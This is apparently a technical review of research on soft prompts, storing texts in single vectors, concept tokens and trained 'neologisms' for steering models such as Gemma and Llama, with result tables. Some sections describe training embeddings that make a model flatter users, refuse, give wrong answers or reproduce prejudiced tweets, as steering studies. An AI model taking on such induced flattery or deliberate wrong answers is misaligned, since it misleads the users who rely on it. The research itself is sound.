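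Another safeguard is to test the text on the data that trained the soft prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) has the model describe its soft prompt, but the model often produces a generic instruction to be a helpful assistant. The paper therefore tries each candidate text as a prompt and keeps the one with the lowest training loss. Unlike the comparison with a known task, this check doesn't require anyone to know the right description in advance.

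### Where the other 68% goes

Translation errors account for some of the missing performance, since only about a quarter of the translations worked at least as well as the true task description. But even perfect translations would have left most of the gap, because the original human-written instructions scored only 0.236 on the training tasks, about a third of the soft prompts' average. The 32% figure therefore mainly reflects the difference between telling a model what to do and training a prompt on 450 examples.

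Some of this difference probably comes from the soft prompt's control over the format of the answers, rather than from what it conveys about the task. It is trained to make the model answer in exactly the form that the examples use, and the score rewards matching words. If the correct output is "A", a model that explains its choice in a full sentence loses most of the points. In an extreme case, Ramati and colleagues used a list of news topics as a prompt. It scored 8.4%, compared with 95% for the soft prompt it described. Random guessing among the four topics would score 25%, so the model must often have answered with something else, probably because the list came with no instruction.

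The scores also depend on which model reads the text. When Kongsomjit and colleagues gave the same translations to GPT-4o mini instead of Llama, the scores rose, so some of the loss with Llama must have come from how well that model followed the instructions.

Soft prompts may also encode how to solve a task, such as which words to treat as evidence. The translator never learned to describe this, because its training descriptions state only what the task is. Some of this content can still be put into words, since InSPEcT found some of it in the biased words from SNLI. No experiment has yet isolated content that cannot be expressed in language. That would require searching for the best possible text.

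The percentage can also mislead because it is a ratio of raw scores, which include whatever the model would achieve with an uninformative prompt. In the object-detection experiments in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, replacing the learned vectors with their nearest words lowered the score from 13.1 to 9.9, or 76% of the original. But the model scored 8.9 with no soft prompt, so the words kept only about a quarter of the improvement.

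## How much one embedding can hold, and what finding one proves

Soft prompts often carry information that descriptions of them leave out. In 2025, two groups of researchers measured how much a single vector can hold by training one to make a frozen model reproduce a text word for word. The longest texts had more than 1,500 tokens, and the method also worked on several hundred tokens of random words. Finding an embedding that produces a certain output therefore doesn't prove that the model already had a matching concept, since no model has a concept of a random list of words.

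### Storing a text in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed a separate random vector before each text and trained it for up to 5,000 steps to make every token of the text more probable. They then looked for the longest texts on which a model, given the trained vector, predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly.

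The texts included passages from old books, which might have been in the models' training data, and fan fiction published after October 2024, which could not have been. The rest were random texts made of words drawn from a list of 100,000. Results for the books and the fan fiction were almost the same, so the results for the books were not simply due to memorization.

A language model can predict part of an ordinary text without any help, so the number of tokens overstates what the vector contributes. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured the information gain in bits:

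information gain = Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ | *e*, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where tᵢ is the i-th token of the text and *e* is the vector. If the model gives a token a probability of 1/8 without the vector and nearly 1 with it, the vector has contributed 3 bits.

| Model | Longest book passage (tokens) | Longest random text (tokens) | Information gain, books (bits) | Information gain, random text (bits) |
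|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce book passages twice as long as the random texts it could reproduce, but the vector contributed about the same number of bits to both. The rest of the information came from the model's knowledge of English. In general, a model could reproduce a text perfectly if the text's total unpredictability, measured in bits, was below a limit specific to that model.

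A vector of *d* numbers with *b* bits each can specify at most *d* · *b* / log₂|V| arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of |V| tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 4,096 × 16 / 17, or about 3,900 tokens, so the model used only part of the vector's capacity. More vectors hold more text, and with 16, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens.

Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, used the same technique on 60 shorter texts: 20 short and 20 longer passages from a recent English blog post, and 20 passages from a Spanish university website. The longer passages averaged 213 tokens and the Spanish ones 237. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 60 texts, Llama 3.2 3B reproduced 27, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 19, and GPT-2 reproduced 11, all of them short.

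### Errors in the first two tokens

Kuratov and colleagues measured their 99% accuracy while giving the model the correct preceding text at every position, so one mistake could not lead to another. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the remaining errors were mostly in the first two tokens. When the model had to continue from its own output, an early error disrupted everything after it. In one set of runs, Llama 3.1 8B predicted 99.1% of tokens correctly when given the true preceding text, but only 0.4% when it wrote the text by itself.

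Tarasov and colleagues instead started with one token and added the next only when the vector reproduced all the tokens so far. With Llama 3.1 8B, a vector could hold an average of 1,438 tokens, and the model predicted every one correctly when given the correct preceding text. When the model generated the text by itself, accuracy fell to 68.5%, because small rounding differences between the two ways of running the model changed which token scored highest in near-ties. Requiring the correct token to score highest by a clear margin raised accuracy to 97% but reduced the average length to 1,251 tokens.

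### Many vectors for the same text

In the toy model with two output words, several different vectors worked equally well. Kuratov and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a real model. They trained vectors for the same 64-token text from different random starting values, and many were no more similar to each other than to vectors for other texts. Some points on the straight line between two such vectors did not reproduce the text. Tarasov and colleagues compared vectors trained from the same starting value with different learning rates. The finished vectors worked equally well but were about 1.5 times as far from each other as from their common starting point.

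*Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) describes a related method in which two learned vectors make a model output hundreds of tokens at once. Vectors that produced the same text formed connected regions, and curved paths could join them. Equivalent vectors may therefore be less isolated than the straight lines suggest.

In *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) tested whether such pairs of vectors reflect the meaning of a text. They trained vectors for texts, misspelled copies and paraphrases. In two-dimensional plots of one vector from each pair, versions of the same text tended to cluster together. In plots of the other vector, they did so only weakly. Pulling the second vector strongly towards a standard representation of the text's meaning made reconstruction much worse. Reproducing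 a text evidently does not require a vector that represents its meaning in the usual way.

### Reciting a text without being able to use it

Sastre and Rosá could not get the model to do anything with a stored text except reproduce it. They suspect that answering questions about the text would require fine-tuning.

Tarasov and colleagues found that the vectors also interfere with how a model processes ordinary text. For each question in HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a short text, they trained a vector to reproduce the text and placed it before the text. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, although the prompt still contained all the information it needed. On a test that requires written answers, a vector trained on the whole prompt reduced accuracy almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm.

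To locate the cause, Tarasov and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the vector in some of its layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored accuracy on HellaSwag, but the model could no longer recite the text. Recitation therefore depends on the same early attention to the vector that disrupts normal reading. The researchers call this "brittle steering", as opposed to storing information that the model can use flexibly.

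### What the existence of a vector proves

A single vector can make Llama 3.1 8B write hundreds of tokens of random words, so finding a vector that produces some behaviour does not show that the model already represented that behaviour as a concept. Sastre and Rosá also got the model to reproduce Spanish tweets that expressed prejudice against minorities. This shows that a suitable input can force the model to write such tweets, but not whether the model tends to write them.

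One objection is that a behaviour differs from a text. A vector for flattery has to work with many questions, and it may not have room to store a separate answer to each. If a vector provides an information gain of 100 bits on each of 1,000 unrelated questions, the total is 100,000 bits. But a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers contains only 65,536 bits, and Kuratov and colleagues never got an average of more than 5,000 from one. A vector with that total gain must rely on something the answers have in common. With only ten questions, the total would be 1,000 bits, and the vector could have stored each answer separately.

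Testing the vector on new questions is a more direct way to rule out memorisation. Even if it passes, the feature shared by the training answers may be more superficial than the concept. For example, a vector trained on flattering answers might only make the model open with praise. Genewein and colleagues also got an untrained network to predict coin flips, so success on new inputs does not always depend on anything the network learned in training. The evidence is stronger if the vector also works in ways that its training did not reward, such as after "do not" in an instruction.

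### Concept Tokens

In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) tried to capture a concept instead of a memorised text by training one embedding on many definitions of the concept. They replaced the concept's name with a new token wherever it occurred in the definitions, then trained the token's embedding on all of them with the usual likelihood loss. The memory token is the special case where there is only one definition and the token is placed at the beginning.

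If two definitions begin with the new token and then differ, no vector can make both continuations certain. Sastre and Rosá hypothesize that the best compromise between the definitions is the vector that captures the concept. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a vector could also reduce the loss by capturing the definitions' shared vocabulary and style. Neologism learning trains the new word on example answers rather than definitions.

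The first experiment was about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. GPT-5 wrote 20 paragraphs defining them, with 102 mentions of the word. Sastre and Rosá trained the token on these paragraphs separately, then on all of them joined into one text. The second stage is closer to the memorisation setting the method was meant to avoid.

They then asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from Wikipedia, without giving it the articles that contain the answers. The system prompt, a general instruction that precedes the question, told the model to generate the token, told it not to, or did not mention the token. Two other prompts used the ordinary word "hallucinations", and one of them included the full definitions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the answers. Precision is the share of attempted answers that were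 correct.

| System prompt | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about hallucinations | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| "Do not generate" the token | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| "Generate" the token | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |
| "Do not generate hallucinations" | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| The same, with the definitions | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |

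Forbidding the token reduced hallucinations, mainly because the model declined to answer more often. It also gave fewer correct answers, so precision did not improve. The ordinary word reduced hallucinations slightly more, without any training. Sastre and Rosá suggest that the model cannot predict which of its answers will be wrong, in which case even a perfect concept of hallucination would not help it decline the right questions.

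The effect of asking for the token is less certain. Hallucinations rose by only 2.5 percentage points, which could be chance, and refusals also rose. The fall in precision from 46.7% to 34.6% is better evidence that the token made answers less reliable. The experiment also has no control with an unrelated token, and "Do not generate" followed by almost anything might make a model more cautious.

Forbidding the token led to nearly the same total as supplying the definitions, but the two often led to different outcomes on the same question. Agreement between them was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the token was not just a shorter form of the definitions.

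### Correcting learners' English

The concept in the second experiment was recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a learner's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake. If a pupil says "she like reading", the teacher might reply "She likes reading. What kind of books does she enjoy?" Sastre and Rosá trained a token on eight definitions of recasting, again written by GPT-5.

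The test used 306 answers based on the writing of Uruguayan schoolchildren, 215 of which contained mistakes. The model had to hold a conversation, correct mistakes by recasting and ask follow-up questions. People classified all the replies.

| Instruction | Mistakes recast | Mistakes corrected explicitly | Correct answers "corrected" anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to correct | 23.3% | 23.7% | 7.7% |
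| Use the token's technique | 62.3% | 26.0% | 53.8% |
| Do not use the token's technique | 20.5% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Use recasting (ordinary word) | 16.7% | 78.1% | 70.3% |
| The same, with the definitions | 94.0% | 5.6% | 90.1% |

Here the token did much better than the ordinary word "recasting", which mostly led the model to point out mistakes explicitly. The instruction to correct mistakes was the same in both cases, so the difference in style must come from the token. The vector had evidently captured something from the definitions that the word did not evoke.

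The model recast most often when given the full definitions, but it did so almost regardless of whether the pupil had made a mistake. When a pupil correctly wrote "she's 14 years old", it replied "She's fourteen years old" and left out the follow-up question. Overall, it asked a follow-up question in 63.1% of cases with the definitions and 98.0% with the token. The token was easier to combine with other instructions, unlike the vectors that stored whole texts. However, it still led the model to "correct" more than half of the answers that had no mistakes.

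The model could recast when given the definitions, so the token did not have to add a new ability. But the experiment does not show that the model had a ready-made concept of recasting. The token's vector may have combined simpler behaviors, such as repeating a sentence and fixing its grammar.

### A real tower and an invented one

To test whether a token can also store facts, Sastre and Rosá trained one on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about the Austral Tower, a Montevideo landmark that Claude 4 Sonnet invented. They then tried ten prompts with each token, asking for facts, summaries, jokes and comparisons.

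With the Eiffel Tower token, the model named the builder and the location correctly and wrote accurate summaries. With the Austral Tower token, it described a large, famous tower in Montevideo but made up the builder, the height and the construction date. The location was also uncertain. In one unfinished sentence about which of two towers to visit, the model gave Buenos Aires a higher probability than Montevideo as the next words.

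Both articles contained the facts, so the contrast suggests that the Eiffel Tower facts came mainly from the model's weights and the token only had to select them. The Austral Tower token is like the sparrow in Rumelhart and Todd's network, which acquired the general properties of birds from its position among them. A position among landmarks implies that a tower is tall and attracts visitors, but it doesn't specify when the tower opened.

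A lack of room cannot explain the missing facts, since one vector can make the same model recite more than 1,000 tokens. Training may have been too short, because it made only three passes over the article, while the memory tokens were trained for hundreds or thousands of steps on a single text. Even memorising the article might not have helped, because Sastre and Rosá had already found that the model could not use stored texts to answer questions. The experiment illustrates the difference between selecting a known concept and adding a new one, but it does not measure that difference, because it used only one tower of each kind and reported no numerical scores.

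### Counting vectors as a measure of distance

If the existence of a vector proves little, the number of vectors that a behaviour requires might be more informative. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes this number as a way to find out how close a model is to a behaviour, including dangerous ones that ordinary prompts might not reveal. The conditional distance is

C(M, D, T) = the smallest *n* for which L(M, D, *n*) ≤ T

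where M is the model, D is the set of training examples, T is the highest acceptable loss, and L is the loss with a trained soft prompt of *n* vectors. If there is no obvious threshold, Nordby looks for the point at which further vectors hardly reduce the loss. According to Nordby, a behaviour that needs only one vector is "natural" to the model.

Nordby trained soft prompts to make small Pythia models predict the moves in online chess games. The loss of the 70-million-weight model fell from 2.99 without a prompt to 1.95 with one vector, 1.11 with 64 and 0.99 with 512. Adding another 512 vectors didn't lower it further, which puts the distance at about 512. Even so, the models struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that they had no real ability to play chess and that the many vectors mostly combined other abilities to imitate the format of the moves.

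The capacity results undermine the claim that a distance of one means a behaviour is natural. By this measure, reciting a particular sequence of hundreds of random tokens is as close to Llama 3.1 8B as any behaviour can be.

A large distance can be misleading too. Nordby's 410-million-weight Pythia model could not reliably repeat a nine-token phrase with one vector. The loss was 2.82, a typical probability of 6% per token, and reducing it to almost zero took 64 vectors. Kuratov and colleagues stored 96 tokens in one vector for a model of the same family and size. Nordby's task was different because the prompt had to start the repetition in the middle of varied web pages. But Nordby also trained for only 512 steps, at a tenth of Kuratov's learning rate, and acknowledges that most of the experiments stopped before the loss had settled. The measured distance therefore depends on both the model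 and how well the search worked.

The number of vectors a behaviour needs is also hard to compare between models, because a vector can hold more in some models than in others. In Kuratov and colleagues' experiments, one vector contributed about 12 times as many bits in Llama 3.1 8B as in Pythia 160M. A larger model may therefore need fewer vectors for a behaviour even if the behaviour is no more natural to it.

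## Teaching a language model new words for concepts

In February 2025, Hewitt and colleagues argued that people need new words to understand and control AI systems, and they proposed training neologisms, or new words for use in ordinary requests. A second paper, in October 2025, tested the method on a wider range of concepts. Other researchers have since compared it with fine-tuning and tried to teach models words for skills.

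### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and models have different concepts. Some concepts exist only in people or only in machines, and those that seem to be shared probably differ in detail. Their clearest examples come from board games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in a match that included a move top players found very surprising, and the general idea behind that move is still unclear. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world title, which shows that people can learn machine concepts that are new even to experts.

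On this view, understanding AI is a communication problem. People need to explain their concepts to models and learn the models' own concepts, and they use words to solve such problems among themselves. A useful word has the right level of abstraction. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific, while "thing" is so general that it conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues compare being too specific to describing every computation in a network, and being too general to testing only its inputs and outputs.

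New words may also keep researchers from assuming that a model's concepts match their own. For example, OpenAI found that the activity of a single unit in a network tracked the sentiment of a text, and called the unit a "sentiment neuron". The familiar name suggests that the unit follows the human idea of sentiment, whereas an invented name would remind researchers to check whether it does.

These arguments explain why a well-chosen word would be useful, but they don't show that gradient descent will find one.

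### Objections and replies

One objection to inventing new words is that existing language is enough. People routinely describe unfamiliar things with familiar words, and nobody understands a concept that nobody can describe. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may exist for every concept, but argue that it could be too long to use. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat its definition each time, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to want new words, but if a long description would do, they are a great convenience rather than a necessity, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

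Another objection is that the gap between human and model concepts will close by itself as models get better at human language. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have narrowed while models were approaching human ability, but will widen as models surpass it. They add that models still react to meaningless changes in a prompt in ways nobody can explain. Their reply is most convincing for programs like AlphaZero, which learned without human games. Language models learn from human text, so their concepts might stay closer to ours. Hewitt and colleagues do not measure the gap in the paper.

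Some researchers would prefer a complete map of a model's internal mechanisms, with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand the system. They also question how detailed such a map should be, since it could go from layers down to single units, computer code and eventually atoms. A complete map may not be enough to understand a model, but researchers could still use a partial one to trace what a new word does inside it.

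### From soft prompt to word

A neologism differs from a one-vector soft prompt only in how people use it. Users choose where to write it, and the words around it can modify it. Hewitt and colleagues hope the model will then apply what it has learned about combining words.

The first experiments used Gemma 2B, a small open model, and replaced "Ensure" with a new word in the instruction "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". The original model never reached the required length on the test questions, but with the new word it often did. The responses that met the requirement were not always good. One tiramisu recipe listed ladyfingers as an ingredient but never used them.

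They also trained a new word for what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 questions and scored them from 1 to 5, and they trained the word to favour the best answers over the worst. When asked for an "extremely" good answer, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma wrote answers that it scored at 3.8 on average. For "extremely not" good answers, the average was 3.2. In one of these, Gemma refused to give a recipe, saying that cooking with hazardous ingredients could cause harm. The difference in scores is small, but the training included no negated requests.

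### How the training works

For the October paper, Hewitt and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B, a newer model trained to follow instructions. They added one row to its embedding table for each concept. Each row started from the embedding of a neutral word, which was "accurate" for three concepts about length and "single" for four others.

Hewitt and colleagues took 700 questions from LIMA, a collection of varied requests, and added "Give me a ___ answer" to each, with the new word in the gap. A stronger language model wrote three answers to each question, following an instruction such as "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible". Gemma's training examples left out this instruction. Each of the 2,100 examples per concept contained a question with the new word, a "chosen" answer that showed the concept, and a "rejected" answer typical of Gemma's default behaviour.

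The loss, called APO-up, compares the trained word with its starting point. Let p be the probability of an answer with the current embedding and p₀ its probability with the starting embedding. Each answer *y* to a prompt *x* gets a reward

r(*y*) = β · log [ p(*y* | *x*) / p₀(*y* | *x*) ]

where β is a constant. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. With *y*_c for the chosen answer and *y*_r for the rejected one, the loss is

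L = −log σ( r(*y*_c) − r(*y*_r) ) − log σ( r(*y*_c) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. The first term by itself is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train models on pairs of answers. It only requires the chosen answer to gain on the rejected one.

The second term prevents a failure that Hewitt and colleagues saw in their early experiments, where both answers became less likely and the model's text became incoherent. Suppose β is 0.2, and the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers start at −100 and −80. Both rewards start at 0, and each term of the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the log-probabilities to −110 and −130, the rewards become −2 and −10. The first term falls almost to 0, even though the chosen answer is less likely than before. The second term rises to 2.13, which pushes the chosen answer's probability back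 up.

### A sign error in the published formula

Both papers by Hewitt and colleagues print the first term differently, as

−log σ( β log [p(*y*_c) / p(*y*_r)] + β log [p₀(*y*_c) / p₀(*y*_r)] )

The plus sign should be a minus. For the loss, Hewitt and colleagues cite *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024). That paper measures every reward relative to the original model, which means subtracting the original model's log-ratio. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues define two versions, APO-zero and APO-down, and say that others are possible, of which APO-up is one.

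The plus is probably a misprint, because the position paper's verbal explanation also describes a change relative to the original ratio. If the training code contained it, each example would still move the new word in the same direction, since the original model's part is a constant, but the examples would count very differently. In the calculation above, the first term would start from −8 instead of 0 and have nearly its maximum effect on the new word. For a pair whose chosen answer started out more likely by the same margin, the term would start from 8 and have almost no effect.

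### Seven concepts in Gemma

Hewitt and colleagues tested each word on 100 new questions. They counted words or sentences where they could, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro score flattery, refusals and wrong answers from 1 to 10. They then calculated how much of the gap between Gemma's default answers and the training answers the new word had closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − default score) / (training score − default score)

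The table also shows results for training with the ordinary likelihood loss and for putting ten examples in the prompt instead of training a word.

| Concept | Default answers | Training answers | Gap closed, APO-up | Gap closed, likelihood loss | Gap closed, examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 4% | – |
| Short text | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 103% | – |
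| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 99% | 71% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 30% | 13% |
| Flattery | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 65% | 30% |
| Refusal | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | 79% | 67% |
| Wrong answer | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 110% | 49% |
| Average | | | 92% | 70% | 46% |

The words made Gemma behave almost exactly like the training answers, except for long text. A figure above 100% means Gemma went further than the training answers, which is not necessarily better. The word for long text raised the average length only to about 1,040 words. Gemma itself may be the obstacle, because a detailed written instruction to be exhaustive closed just 39% of the gap.

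Examples in the prompt did much worse than trained words, which closed about 100% of the gap on the same five concepts, though each word was trained on 2,100 examples and the prompt contained only ten. But with the same ten examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% of the gap and Gemini 2.5 Pro closed 86%, so a trained word may help less when a model learns well from its prompt.

Five more concepts came from AxBench, a benchmark for methods that steer language models. They included references to islands, forms of the word "write" and references to payments. A model with the islands concept might answer a question about how to get promoted by talking about being surrounded by water, far from the "promotion mainland". The benchmark gives up to 2 points each for showing the concept, writing fluently and following the original instruction, and combines the three scores into one.

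The new words scored between 1.54 and 1.91 overall, compared with 1.72 to 1.92 for a written description of the concept and at most 0.4 with neither in the prompt. Only the word for payments was clearly worse than its description, mostly because the answers strayed from the question. Gemma had written the training answers for these words itself, with the description in its prompt, so the words worked as short substitutes for instructions it could already follow. The concepts are also easy to recognise from the vocabulary of an answer, so success on them is weak evidence that the method works for subtler ones.

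### Paraphrases, negation and pairs

A word should still work when the sentence around it changes. Hewitt and colleagues tested this for five of the seven concepts, using other phrasings, requests containing "not", and requests for two concepts at once. They compared the original words with words trained on 16 phrasings, six of them negated. For the negated phrasings, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

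They also tried limiting the embedding's length by adding a penalty of 0.1 · max(‖*e*‖ − 1, 0) to the loss. The penalty is zero when the length is at most 1.

| Request | Trained on one phrasing | Trained on 16 phrasings | 16 phrasings and length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original phrasing | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| One concept, varied phrasing | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| One concept, negated | 76% | 89% | 91% |
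| Two concepts | 52% | 76% | 54% |
| Two concepts, one negated | 80% | 76% | 89% |

For a negated concept, the score is 100% minus the gap closed, so a word with no effect would score 100%. The 76% in the first column means that negated requests, such as one for a "not" flattering answer, closed only 24% of the gap on average. Other changes of phrasing closed 75%, so "not" did more than make the request unfamiliar. The new words had never occurred with a negation in training, so the result suggests that Gemma processes the embedding at least partly as a word.

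The new words worked less well in pairs than singly. When a request contained two words trained on one phrasing, they closed only about half the gap. More varied training helped, but adding the length penalty cancelled nearly all of that gain, although it improved results for single words. The models trained on 16 phrasings also generally had ten times as many training steps, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

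### Training three words together

In a separate experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, with some examples that combined two or all three. "Short" meant fewer characters, and "numerical" meant more digits. "Likely" meant that Gemini, a stronger model, gave the answer a higher average probability than it gave a reference answer. People can't easily judge this by reading, so "likely" is closer than flattery to the machine concepts described in the position paper. The concepts conflict, because a shorter answer usually has fewer numbers.

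The table compares the new words with few-shot prompting, using five examples in the prompt. For combinations, the score is the harmonic mean of the success rates for the requested concepts, so a low success rate for any one concept lowers it sharply. The last column shows how often the answers were "likely" when the request used the new words, whether or not it asked for likely answers.

| Requested | Few-shot score | Neologism score | Rate of "likely" answers with neologisms |
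|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

The trained words had a clear advantage only for requests involving "likely", and few-shot prompting was much better for "short". It is also unclear how much the word for "likely" captures probability. The word for "short" produced likely answers 72% of the time, more often than the word for "likely" did, and 63% of the answers to requests for "likely" were short. The two concepts overlapped in the training data, so training may have mixed part of one concept into the word for the other.

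But shortness can't be the whole explanation. Adding "likely" to a request for "numerical" raised the rate of likely answers from 10% to 24%, while the share of short answers stayed at about 4%.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights in place and trains small matrices that are added to them. In Mistral 7B, their LoRA version trained 3.4 million numbers, whereas a neologism has 4,096. They taught the model to answer in under 50 words and, separately, to answer simply enough for schoolchildren. They trained both methods on the same 1,030 questions with the APO-up loss, this time printed with the minus sign, and tested them on 300 questions.

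| Method | Gap closed, short answers | Gap closed, answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Neologism | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| LoRA | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Both neologisms in one request | 84.5% | 23.4% |

LoRA's negative result comes from answers in which the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. LoRA closed 86.9% of the gap when measured by median length instead of mean length. Park and colleagues did not tune LoRA's settings, which they say limits the comparison. For example, they used the same learning rate for both methods, although the best rate for training 4,096 numbers may not suit 3.4 million. They also trained the word for children's answers for ten passes over the data and LoRA for only five. Each pass took 54 minutes for the word and 89 for LoRA, but the word took longer to train in total.

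The written instruction is a more informative comparison. It required no training, matched the neologism on short answers, and beat it on answers for children. For concepts this easy to describe, a new word is shorter than an instruction but doesn't give better control over the model.

When a request contained both words, the answers were still fairly short but hardly more suitable for children than the default ones. Park and colleagues had trained the words separately, each in a single phrasing. Gemma's words also combined poorly when trained this way, so the problem may lie in the training examples rather than in the use of a single vector. If a word always appears alone in training, its vector is never trained to preserve the effects of other words.

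### Words for skills

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, addressed this problem by training each new word together with skills the model already had. Their words stand for procedures rather than styles, and each consists of 20 learned vectors. They were partly inspired by ordinary words that seem to work this way. Four open models performed the logical operation XOR more accurately when the prompt named the operation than when the prompt described it. Using the name "XNOR", which is about 15 times rarer in books, did not improve accuracy on the XNOR task.

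For the main experiment, Berthon and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to perform seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them, adding 1 to each or replacing odd digits with 1 and even digits with 0. The model also learned to perform up to three operations in sequence. They then froze the model's weights and trained words for two new operations. SHIFT moves the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. INV-POL replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1, so 472 becomes 101.

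Berthon and colleagues left one known operation out of each training run, then tested requests that combined it with the new operation. They compared their new words with LoRA and with a soft prompt of 20 vectors. All three methods were nearly perfect on the kinds of combinations used in training. On combinations with the left-out operation, the new words did best and LoRA did worst. The soft prompt had the same number of vectors, the same starting values and as much training data as the new words, so its lower accuracy suggests that placing a learned vector inside the request helps it combine with other instructions.

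Training a word in combination with others improved its accuracy on pairs with the missing operation. For INV-POL, average accuracy was 36% when the word was trained only by itself, 60% when it was also trained in pairs, and 85% when groups of three were added. For SHIFT, the figures were 46%, 72% and 72%. Five vectors per word were enough for the familiar combinations, but accuracy on new ones fell when a word had more than 20, probably because the extra capacity made it easier to overfit the training combinations.

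The averages hide SHIFT's poor results with sorting. It scored 92% when combined with adding 1, but only 52% and 46% when combined with sorting in ascending and descending order. In half of the sorting questions, the sort came last, which erases any effect of the shift. A model that ignored the new word would therefore get about half of them right, so there is little sign that SHIFT combined with sorting at all.

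Berthon and colleagues also put the two separately trained words in one request. The model performed both operations far more accurately than when it had 20 to 200 examples in its prompt instead. This result is better than the one Park and colleagues got with their pair of words. The baseline may be weak, though, because a model with half a billion weights, fine-tuned on a single format, may not learn well from examples.

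It is less clear that the words taught the model new skills. INV-POL is equivalent to adding 1 to each digit, with 9 becoming 0, and then applying the known odd-even operation, so the embedding might only have had to trigger two procedures already in the frozen weights. There is no similarly obvious way to build SHIFT from the seven operations. Berthon and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a target close to what the model learned in its original training, which is consistent with the limits that Petrov and Genewein and their colleagues found for soft prompts.

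In a final test using ordinary language, Llama 3.2 3B had to write short texts on a given topic that illustrated two forms of reasoning, modus ponens and the statistical syllogism. Berthon and colleagues trained a neologism for each form on 300 texts by GPT-5, none of which had to illustrate both. On 50 new requests for texts illustrating both forms, LoRA, soft prompts and single neologisms each improved the model's performance on the form they were trained on but not on the other. Using the two neologisms together gave high accuracy on both forms, as graded by GPT-5. The prompts also contained a definition and an example of each form, so the neologisms improved the model's use of explanations already in the prompt.

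## Asking the model what its new word means

Gemma learned its new words only from examples of answers, without being told that one word stood for flattery and another for refusing to answer. When Hewitt and colleagues asked it to explain the words, some of its replies were accurate. They use the term self-verbalization for a model describing in ordinary language what a neologism means to it. If such descriptions are accurate, they can help interpret learned vectors without relying on the nearest words in the vocabulary.

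The model's description of the neologism may be fluent but made up. To check it, Hewitt and colleagues put the description in the prompt in place of the neologism and measure whether the behaviour remains. They call this plug-in evaluation.

### The case of "lack"

The idea came from an informal experiment in which Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B for ten synonyms of a word they had trained for single-sentence answers. The response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", pronounced "ti-ak-o-i", and its list of synonyms included "no", "absence", "zero", "void" and "lack". The etymology was made up, and none of these words means "brief". Hewitt recalls in the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* having taken the response for a negative result.

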